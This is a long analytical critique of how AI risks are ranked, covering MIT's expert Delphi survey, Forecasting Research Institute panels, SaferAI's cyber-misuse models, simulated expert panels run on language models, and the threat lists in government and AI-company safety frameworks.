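A panel that retains its members may still be unrepresentative. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. About 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Only nine members worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government, so the panel included few people who build the newest systems or see classified intelligence about attackers.

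Experts also chose which risks to rate, based on where they considered themselves expert. The number who claimed expertise in a domain ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. The study included no calibration questions, so nobody knows which of those 84 are well calibrated.

### What they estimated

For each risk, experts distributed 100 points across five levels of harm. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

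| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | None, but up to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
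| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech explains that if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any type reached. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the answers and anonymous comments, with AI-written summaries.

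MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* ranks AI risks by mean severity. Each severity level has a number, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and the mean is the sum of each number multiplied by its level's probability. In the paper's example, a risk has a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent minor, 30 percent substantial, 15 percent severe and 5 percent catastrophic. The products are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, so the mean severity is 2.55. The team then averaged the experts' answers, giving each equal weight.

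### Does the order hold?

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts who claimed the domain | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Same chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
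| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The order of the five risks by mean severity is almost meaningless, because the first three are tied and the fifth is only 0.05 lower. False information, the fifth, would have tied for first if the average expert rating it had moved five of their 100 points up one severity level.

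The chances of catastrophe differ more, but all five intervals contain the range from 16.9 to 18.1 percent. A better test is how often two risks would switch places if another panel of the same size rated them. If no expert had rated more than one risk, the published intervals would imply that weapons and cyberattacks overtake dangerous capabilities in about 45 percent of such panels, power centralisation in about 19 percent, and false information in fewer than 1 percent. Some experts rated several risks, which probably makes these reversals a little less common. The data therefore support ranking false information below dangerous capabilities on this measure, but they can't establish the order of the leading risks. A rank interval for each risk would have made this clear.

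The two measures also produce different lists. Each level on the severity scale covers losses about a hundred times larger than those at the level below, so mean severity gives little extra weight to the worst outcomes. A risk certain to cost $100 million has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible harm and a $100 billion catastrophe, although the second risk's expected loss is 500 times larger. An official who cares most about catastrophes should use the probabilities instead.

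Ranking the risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe would remove false information from the top five. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lower the chance of a catastrophe from AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals) by 8 points, to 9 percent, so the chance under business as usual is about 17 percent. The chance for governance failure is about 14 percent. Both are higher than false information's 12.8 percent. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) wrongly presented the five risks with the highest mean severity as the five most likely to be catastrophic.

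The order changes again in the mitigation scenario. Competitive dynamics falls from 16.6 to 7 percent, while environmental harm is at 12 percent, level with weapons and cyberattacks. At most 34 people rated environmental harm, so four answers of 100 percent could produce that average even if everyone else answered zero. The team also deliberately didn't specify any policies for this scenario, so experts may have imagined very different ones.

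### Concern and severity

Everyone on the panel could also pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, whether or not they claimed expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of respondents, followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent. The panel therefore did favour some risks over others, but nearly three quarters of respondents did not choose the top one.

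Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks they hear about often, or that they care about harms the severity scale doesn't fully cover. The scale supports the second explanation. The study defines overreliance partly as emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers loneliness or dependence, so an expert could consider overreliance one of the most important risks and still have to rate it as mild.

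Weapons and cyberattacks rank first or second on all four measures. They tie for first on mean severity, come second on the chance of catastrophe, tie for first on severity with mitigations in place, and lead the list of concerns. This consistency is stronger evidence for a high ranking than their position on any one list, although many of the same people produced all four.

### Different raters, different risks

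The severity ranking compares answers from different groups of people. Suppose pessimists give every risk a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and optimists give every risk 10 percent. If pessimists make up 60 percent of those claiming expertise in weapons and 20 percent of those claiming expertise in fraud, weapons will score 22 percent and fraud 14 percent, even though everyone on the panel considers the two equally dangerous.

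The study's data are public, so researchers could check for this by comparing two risks only among people who rated both. They could also check whether a few people account for most of the average, as the interval for dangerous capabilities suggests. If all 120 experts answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 points around a mean of 21.5 percent. Since nobody can answer below zero, some experts must have given very high probabilities. For example, if four fifths of a panel answered 8 percent and one fifth answered 75 percent, the mean and spread would be almost exactly the same as these, but the median would be 8 percent. The median of the real answers is probably well below 21.5 percent too. Because raters disagreed more about some of the five risks than others, ranking the risks by median might also change their order.

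Comparing the first and third rounds would show how far the experts converged, but not whether they became more accurate. Unchanged answers would also be hard to interpret, because later rounds were pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which someone in a hurry could leave as they were.

### Categories that overlap

The study took its 24 categories from an existing catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the two that ranked highest overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

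Other categories describe causes of harm. Competition between developers does most of its damage by making other risks worse, for example when a company releases a model that helps criminals write malware. Governance failure is similar. An official who used this list to divide a budget could count the same attack under four headings.

Adding up the probabilities wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because that chance depends on how the risks are related. If the top five risks were independent, their figures would imply a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If a single event would set off all five, that chance could be as low as 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

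A bigger problem for ranking misuse threats is that only three of the 24 categories concern deliberate misuse: weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, and disinformation and surveillance. The first ranks above the other two on mean severity. But the study doesn't show whether engineered pathogens are a greater threat than malware aimed at water plants, because both belong to that first category, along with autonomous and nuclear weapons. A malware analyst and a virologist could each have rated the whole category while thinking only about their own field.

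Saeri and colleagues reasonably argue that splitting the broad categories further would have overloaded the experts. The survey already asked for ratings under two scenarios, plus the vulnerability of 14 industries and the responsibilities of different organisations. They suggest studying the highest-priority risks in more detail, which is essential for weapons and cyberattacks.

### What a 21 percent chance of catastrophe includes

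Axios opened its article by putting the odds at one in five that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The opening leaves out the other ways to reach the top level, including a $100 billion loss or a global loss of privacy, though the article gives the full definition further down.

These outcomes aren't equally bad. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion in the estimates, so a million deaths would equal more than $8 trillion, or about 80 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not match across types of harm. For example, they suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths.

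Financial losses can also reach the threshold gradually, because the question asks about harm over five years and doesn't require a single event. One expert on discrimination wrote that its cost would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year even with mitigations, which adds up to the $100 billion threshold over five years. Another expected systemic discrimination affecting millions of people, but gave 70 percent to "substantial" harm, 30 percent to "severe" and zero to "catastrophic". Their answers may differ only because they added up the same expected harm differently.

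The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. "Severe" still ends at $10 billion, so a risk that costs $10 billion a year, or $50 billion over five years, fits neither level.

The answer format may have raised the lowest estimates. When people distribute points across five levels, many will put a few in each, and someone with no idea might give each level 20. That could help explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe with mitigations. One of the 24 is harm to AI systems themselves, which the ten areas of harm don't cover. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts because experts had struggled to apply the scale, but it is still counted among the 24.

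They describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks. But they later argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. MIT Sloan goes further and puts the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The frameworks the paper cites include American guidelines for dam safety. Engineers can inspect a dam and compare it with many others, so applying the same standard to untested opinions about AI treats those opinions as more precise than they are. This survey can't establish that the risks are intolerable, though they may well be.

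Some public summaries are also misleading. MIT's *Delphi findings* describes its bars as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic", but they show the average probability that experts gave to that level. An average of 21 percent could mean that every expert answered 21 percent, or that 21 percent of them were certain of a catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The University of Queensland (2026) quotes a list of top priorities that includes governance failure, which isn't among the five most severe risks in the paper.

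Despite these problems, the study does several things better than most risk rankings. Saeri and colleagues used one scale for every risk and asked for probabilities across the whole range of harm, so readers can re-rank the risks by whichever outcome they care about. They published intervals, written reasons and data, and they say that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Most of the criticisms here rely on information they disclosed.

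### A second panel and a lower number

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent.

Both groups of forecasters thought that if such an event occurred, there was a 50 percent chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25 percent chance by 2031. Multiplying gives an implied chance by 2031:

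- experts: 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16 percent
- superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, or about 18 percent

These results come from multiplying two medians, so no participant necessarily gave them, and they may differ from the median of the participants' own products. The institute's wording is also somewhat unclear about whether the one-in-four chance assumes that the event happens. If it doesn't, the figure for both groups is 25 percent.

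At 16 percent, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the Delphi:

| | Delphi, weapons and cyberattacks | Longitudinal panel |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | 50 |
| Financial loss needed | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Other harms that count | Yes, including loss of rights, democracy or privacy | No |
| Causes covered | One of 24 categories | Any AI-driven event |
| Period | Five years from September 2025 | By 2031 |
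| Assumption about safeguards | No new measures against AI risks | None stated |
| Type of average | Mean | Median |
| Estimate | 21.0% | About 16% |

Any attack that killed a million people would also kill at least 50, so the panel's event should be more likely than the Delphi's, unless the other harms the Delphi counts add enough probability to offset the difference.

Harms that can't be measured in deaths or financial losses probably explain some of it, particularly for power centralisation. But the panel's answers about democracy suggest that this explanation is limited. The median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The Delphi's catastrophic level requires democracy to collapse worldwide within five years, and people who shared the panel's views would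 give that a far lower probability. The explanation is weaker still for weapons and cyberattacks, because the harm they cause is mostly deaths and financial losses.

Gradual losses may matter more. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, most of which had no recorded link to AI. Even if AI progresses slowly, the panel's median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that pace, total reported American losses from 2026 onwards would pass $100 billion during 2029. A Delphi participant who attributed most of this crime to AI could rate it as catastrophic, but a forecaster on the panel would probably not count it as an event.

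The type of average alone could explain the whole gap. If the Delphi's distribution for weapons is as skewed as its interval suggests, the median might be below 16 percent. The assumption about safeguards also raises the Delphi's figure, which falls to 12 percent with mitigations. The two panels also had different members, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the wording. Giving half of each panel the other panel's question would show this with little extra work.

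Saeri and colleagues argue that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude", and cite a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) lists a matching question, on events caused by AI malfunction before 2032, at 40 percent. Any estimate from 4 to 100 percent is within an order of magnitude of that forecast, so the test is very easy to pass. The question also covers a smaller death toll than the Delphi's and excludes deliberate misuse.

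### Harm from AI, or harm that involves AI?

When Slattery (2026) announced the Delphi in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered harm from every cause, not just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may have become associated with risks that already existed. The Delphi can't answer this question or measure uplift because it didn't collect baseline estimates of the risks without AI.

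The Forecasting Research Institute came closer by asking about several causes of catastrophe and several rates of AI progress. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 10 percent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause. With slow progress, the chance of an AI catastrophe falls to 2 percent. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the estimates are 1 percent with rapid progress and 0.08 percent with slow progress.

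The panel's forecast of cybercrime is more useful for ranking misuse. The median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion, or 52 percent more, if it progresses rapidly. The difference measures how much a change in AI would matter, though it isn't quite uplift, since both figures include some help from AI. The FBI's yearly reports will also show how accurate the forecast was for whichever scenario occurs. This check matters because experts on this panel have often underestimated AI's progress.

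The panel also separated threats that the Delphi combined, and it placed cyberattacks in a higher tier than deliberate weaponisation. The Delphi may therefore have ranked "weapons and cyberattacks" highly more because of cyberattacks than weapons. But the panel's threshold was only 50 deaths or $100 billion, so engineered pathogens could still be more likely than cyberattacks to kill a million people.

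### Two other rankings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks AI against other dangers, such as war and extreme weather, using a survey of more than 1,300 people. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th for the next two years but 5th for the next ten. The Delphi's five-year period falls between the two, where a small change in the deadline could change AI's rank considerably. Respondents rate severity without giving probabilities, and misuse is spread over several entries, including cyber insecurity and misinformation. A government can therefore use the ranking to gauge how worried leaders are about AI, but not to decide which misuse to tackle first.

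*AI-enabled future crime*, published in 2020 by Caldwell and colleagues at University College London, is an older ranking that covers only crime. Thirty-one people from universities, the police, government and industry assessed 20 crimes on the harm, the criminal's profit, how easy the crime would be and how hard it would be to stop. The Delphi didn't ask how hard each threat would be to stop, which is useful to know when dividing a budget. The group ranked fake audio and video of real people as the greatest concern, years before voice cloning became a routine method of fraud. But engineered pathogens weren't among the 20 crimes, so the ranking can't help a government decide whether to worry more about them or about fraud.

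## How well do threat models and official lists set priorities?

Surveys usually ask experts to judge a whole threat at once. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, splits each threat into quantities that specialists may know something about, such as how often a criminal group attacks. In December 2025 it published nine models of this kind, all for cyberattacks. Governments and AI companies mostly rely on lists of threats to watch, which rarely include estimates of how likely each threat is.

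### SaferAI's nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines types of attacker, target and method into nine scenarios. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. The scenarios include phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of infrastructure and state espionage.

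The team favoured attacks that are common in the records and dropped scenarios that were unrealistic, duplicated others, or in which it expected AI to make little difference. The AI systems of the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, but this can't show that AI worsens most kinds of cyberattack, because the team chose the scenarios partly by whether it expected AI to matter.

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it, because the attacker has to succeed at all of them. The team took the baseline figures, which are for attackers with no useful AI, mostly from data that predate criminals' widespread use of AI. One specialist reviewed each model.

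To estimate uplift, the team asked how each factor would change if a given task were the hardest one an AI system could solve. The tasks came from the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. When a company releases a better model, anyone can find the hardest task it solves and look up the matching risk estimate without reconvening the panel.

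That only works if the benchmarks measure what attackers need. Neither tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or money. Amateur phishing depends on social engineering, so the benchmarks fit that scenario worst. Yet it showed the largest uplift of the nine scenarios at the AI capabilities of October 2025.

### Where the nine experts disagreed

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine accepted. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates and give ranges and reasons for them. They did this twice under the IDEA protocol, with an online workshop led by superforecasters between the rounds.

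The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. If a step succeeds 25 percent of the time without AI, AI can at most quadruple that, but it could multiply the number of attackers by any amount. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts agreed least about the more capable systems, which officials most need to plan for.

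Two of the nine experts gave answers that look like mistakes, and in a panel that small even one odd answer matters. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The other gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if the AI's capability made no difference.

Murray and colleagues gave every expert equal weight and combined their distributions, which amounts to a linear pool. For the human panel, the average increase in total risk was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. A few very high estimates may have pulled the average up, as the fourth expert's answer did for threat Y.

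The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This is a useful check for carelessness, but it can't replace calibration questions, because an expert who confidently disagrees with eight mistaken colleagues would do badly on it.

### How errors in four factors compound

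For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate uplift by playing five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. To test this method, the team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario and compared their estimates with the human panel's.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. But their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. Three of the four main factors are quantities, so these gaps multiply. The following figures are invented:

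| | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 100 | 10 | 20% | $1 million | $200 million |
| Simulated panel, quantities 50% lower | 50 | 5 | 20% | $0.5 million | $25 million |
| Simulated panel, quantities 70% lower | 30 | 3 | 20% | $0.3 million | $5.4 million |

The two panels agree exactly on the chance of success, but the last estimate is 37 times lower than the first. In the real comparison, the human experts in some cases estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

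Errors compound less when they are unrelated. If each of the four factors is typically off by a factor of two, in either direction, the product is typically off by a factor of four, because some of the errors cancel. If all four are too low by a factor of two, the product is too low by a factor of 16. An expert who thinks AI is overhyped may well give low answers for every factor, so the team allowed for related errors by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time instead of mixing different experts' answers.

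Some errors cancel when the result is a ratio. If the damage estimate is double the true figure both with and without AI, the estimated uplift is still correct. The models are therefore more trustworthy for estimating how many times worse AI makes an attack than for predicting which attack will cost the most, which is what a government needs to know when dividing a budget.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the models implied that the AI of October 2025 reduced the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that clumsy AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, which is possible. But the team also found a less interesting cause in how the ranges were averaged. For quantities, it used a distribution whose mean is

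(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $20 million, which gives a mean of about $4.1 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes attacks worse raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a narrow range of $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The modeled mean then falls by 71 percent, to $1.2 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, so some of the apparent reductions come from their overconfidence.

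### Can the cyber models rank threats?

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the results could help with relative comparisons, including setting priorities. That is too optimistic, because the order of the nine scenarios is reliable only if the simulated experts underestimate all of them by about the same factor, and the team could measure the underestimate for only one. If the estimates are three times too low for phishing and ten times too low for sabotage, the two could easily be in the wrong order.

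The models also leave out how defenders will respond. The team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be true for a while. But if a government uses the models to choose its defences, those defences will change the risks it estimated.

The method still has two advantages over a survey. An expert who thinks the total is too high has to say which factor is wrong, so the panel can debate the number of ransomware groups rather than whether AI is dangerous. Some predictions can also be checked against what happens. In their earlier paper on the method, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses don't rise, its builders know they have to revise it.

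### Panels made of language models

Simulated experts would be useful if they worked, because a nine-person panel took weeks or months to cover one scenario. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a simulated panel costs about a thousandth as much as a human one. They tested the quality of the simulated answers mainly on three cybersecurity benchmarks, for which researchers had already measured the success rates of different AI agents.

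They removed one success rate at a time and asked five simulated experts to estimate it. The experts could see the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. In the version of the study from February 2026, the correlations between the estimates and the true rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. (The figures of 0.91 to 0.98 given earlier come from another version.)

This is a good result, but the task resembles interpolating between known scores. In one case, a simulated expert had the scores of two stronger models (55 and 38 percent) and a weaker one (22.5 percent), and sensibly estimated about 30 percent for the model between them. An expert estimating the chance of a deliberate epidemic has no similarly close results to work from.

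On BountyBench, the simulated experts reached a correlation of about 0.82 even when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks. Predicting the average for each type of task gave 0.79, because agents are much better at patching vulnerabilities than at detecting them. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative without names and above 0.85 with them, so there the simulated experts did use prior information about the agents.

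For Cybench and the third benchmark, CyberGym, the researchers compared the simulated experts with a rule that predicts the average of all the other agents' scores. The rule had a correlation of −1, which sounds like a crushing defeat. But it would get −1 on any data. With n agents, the prediction is

(sum of all scores − missing score) ÷ (n − 1)

so a higher missing score always produces a lower prediction. Beating this rule proves very little. A fairer rival would predict each agent's score from its release date or from its results on another benchmark.

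Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the models can judge rare harms. If three attacks have true probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percent, and a simulated panel estimates 10, 20 and 40 percent, the correlation is 1 although every estimate is a hundred times too high. Success rates on benchmarks are mostly well above 1 percent, and a model that can tell 30 percent from 50 percent may be unable to tell 0.1 percent from 1 percent.

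Lorenz and Fritz also had the models repeat SaferAI's malware pilot. The two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points over the five exercises. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from the more worried group by only 5.0 points, which the researchers note is less than the gap between the human groups. The simulated panel must therefore have differed from the other human group by at least 11.6 points. Nobody knows which group was right, and both were very small.

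The comparison favours the human experts on one exercise, called Unbreakable, which had taken human hackers a long time to solve. The simulated experts gave a criminal group with an AI that could solve the exercise a 51 to 61 percent chance of success, while the human groups gave it 30 to 39 percent. Some of the human experts had noticed that the exercise was time-consuming rather than technically difficult, which may explain the gap.

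The biggest obstacle is that five simulated experts don't give independent opinions. When the researchers replaced the varied specialists with five copies of the same "superforecaster", the average estimates in the malware exercises changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. If the simulated experts' errors had a correlation of 0.9, Page's formula implies that averaging five answers would be hardly better than asking for one, even if their agreement made the estimate look precise.

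Simulated panels are better suited to testing a risk model than to supplying its estimates. Organisers can run the same panel hundreds of times, changing one piece of evidence each time, to see which assumptions affect the result most. They can then focus the human experts' time on those assumptions.

### Government and international lists

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks that companies following it must assess. Murray and colleagues summarise them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code, with input from about a thousand interested parties. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must come from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU and be able to spread at scale.

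Those criteria determine whether a risk belongs on the list, not where it ranks. A company has to assess all four, and the code lets it express the results in words, in a matrix or in probabilities. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that nobody can compare. The list helps ensure that companies don't ignore a serious threat, but a government can't use it to divide money between pathogens and malware.

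The UK's National Risk Register does compare risks. The Cabinet Office publishes it as the public version of a classified assessment. Government departments describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and other experts challenge the scores. The likelihood levels have numerical limits:

| Score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
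| 2 | 0.2 to 1% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

However, the register scores deliberate attacks over two years and other risks over five. An attack with a score of 3 has a yearly chance of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 percent, compared with roughly 0.2 to 1 percent for a flood with the same score. A reader who compares their positions on the matrix could underestimate the attack's yearly chance, relative to the flood's, by a factor of 2.5.

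The levels are also narrow compared with the uncertainty about the most serious AI threats. Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic started by lone attackers with AI help is 0.15 to 13 percent a year, or about 0.3 to 24 percent over two years. That covers scores 2, 3 and 4, so a single score would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

The choice of scenario matters as much as the scoring. If officials imagine a cyberattack on one water company instead of ten, the likelihood rises, the impact falls, and the risk moves across the matrix even though the actual threat hasn't changed. The register doesn't publish individual scorers' estimates, so readers can't see whether the scorers disagreed about the scenario or about its likelihood. It also scores cyberattacks and biological attacks without separating out AI's contribution. The government has instead treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a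 long-term problem described outside the matrix.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had the broadest group of contributors. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and reviews the evidence on each. The writers describe disagreements and gaps in words, and did not ask contributors for probabilities or rank the threats. This avoids false precision, but officials who want a ranking have to make their own and may be tempted to use chapter length as a guide.

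### What the AI companies track

Companies' safety frameworks have more direct effects than government lists because they determine which dangers a company tests for before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas that the company chose itself: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be included.

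A danger must meet all five criteria to qualify. Voice-cloning fraud probably fails on novelty, since criminals impersonated people long before AI, even though it causes recorded losses every year. Requiring that a danger be measurable is sensible for a company that has to know when to act, but it makes the list depend partly on which tests exist. OpenAI puts less well-understood dangers, such as AI systems that copy themselves, in a separate group for further research.

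In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian law and the EU code. The new document has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, both on the EU's list, and a section on input from outside experts.

Expert opinion has already contributed to one important decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that, based on evaluations of its Astra model "in addition to expert assessments", the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Adding safeguards when a capability can't be ruled out is cautious, but this standard doesn't give a probability, and neither does the phrase "may be possible" in the Singapore Consensus.

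Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains more about how the company chose its threats. It covers three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company drew on its own risk taxonomies, its staff's expertise and outside research to pick the areas where it thought severe harm was most likely. It then looked for the main paths to that harm and defined the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them.

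The company says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it uses expert-driven estimates for things it can't test. But it describes no procedure for obtaining those estimates, scoring the experts or reporting their disagreements. This matters because its misuse thresholds refer to "additional expected harm", which depends on how likely an attack is, so two assessors who agree about the damage but differ tenfold about the likelihood could disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold.

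Google DeepMind also uses two baselines. It defines the thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' public models can already do. Suppose an attack succeeds 10 percent of the time without AI and 20 percent of the time with any one of three companies' models. Each model doubles the attacker's chances compared with the first baseline, but adds nothing compared with the second if the other two models are already available. All three companies could then reasonably call their own contribution negligible, even though the attacker's chances have doubled.

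Frameworks also change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest adds a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) applies the approach to a single model, with sections on threat modelling, capability tests and external testing.

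Anthropic has moved towards explaining its judgments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for periodic risk reports and external reviews of them. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic said it was concentrating on a small number of "particularly salient catastrophic risks". A threat can be salient because people talk about it a lot, though salience may still be a good guide to what a company should investigate first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. External reviewers help most if they give their own estimates before they see the company's.

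Murray and colleagues criticise company frameworks for measuring what models can do instead of how much harm will result. A company that knows its model passes a hacking test still doesn't know how much a safeguard reduces expected losses. The criticism is fair, but their own results show that estimates of harm are still unreliable. Thresholds also have an advantage for developers because, unlike a government with a fixed budget, a company that can afford to guard against both pathogens and cyberattacks doesn't have to decide which is worse.

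Biological and cyber threats appear on the EU, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lists, but these lists were not drawn up independently. Google DeepMind cites the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks among the work that informed its own, and OpenAI wrote its governance document partly to match the EU code. The lists may all be right, but their agreement should count for much less than it would if each organisation had chosen its threats without seeing the others' choices.

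The table compares these exercises with the 272-expert Delphi by Saeri and colleagues.

| Exercise | Who chose the threats | Procedure for expert judgments | Check on the experts' accuracy | Disagreement published | Order of threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, cyber models | SaferAI, with four cybersecurity experts | IDEA for one scenario, simulated experts for eight | None against real attacks | Yes, as ranges and a comparison of human and simulated experts | Possible, but unreliable |
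| Lorenz and Fritz, simulated panels | Taken from existing studies | Delphi with language models | Benchmark scores only | Yes, between panels | None |
| 272-expert Delphi | Taken from an existing catalogue | Three-round Delphi | None | Yes, with intervals and data | Yes, but the top risks are nearly tied |
| EU code of practice | Experts appointed by the Commission | None | None | No | None |
| UK National Risk Register | Government departments | Scoring bands and expert challenge | None published | No individual estimates | Yes, on a matrix |
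| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers, with international advisers | Evidence review, no elicitation | None | In words | None |
| OpenAI framework | The company, by five criteria | None described | None | No | None |
| Anthropic policy | The company | External review, no elicitation protocol | None | No individual estimates | None |
| Google DeepMind framework | The company, from internal and outside research | None described | None | No | None |
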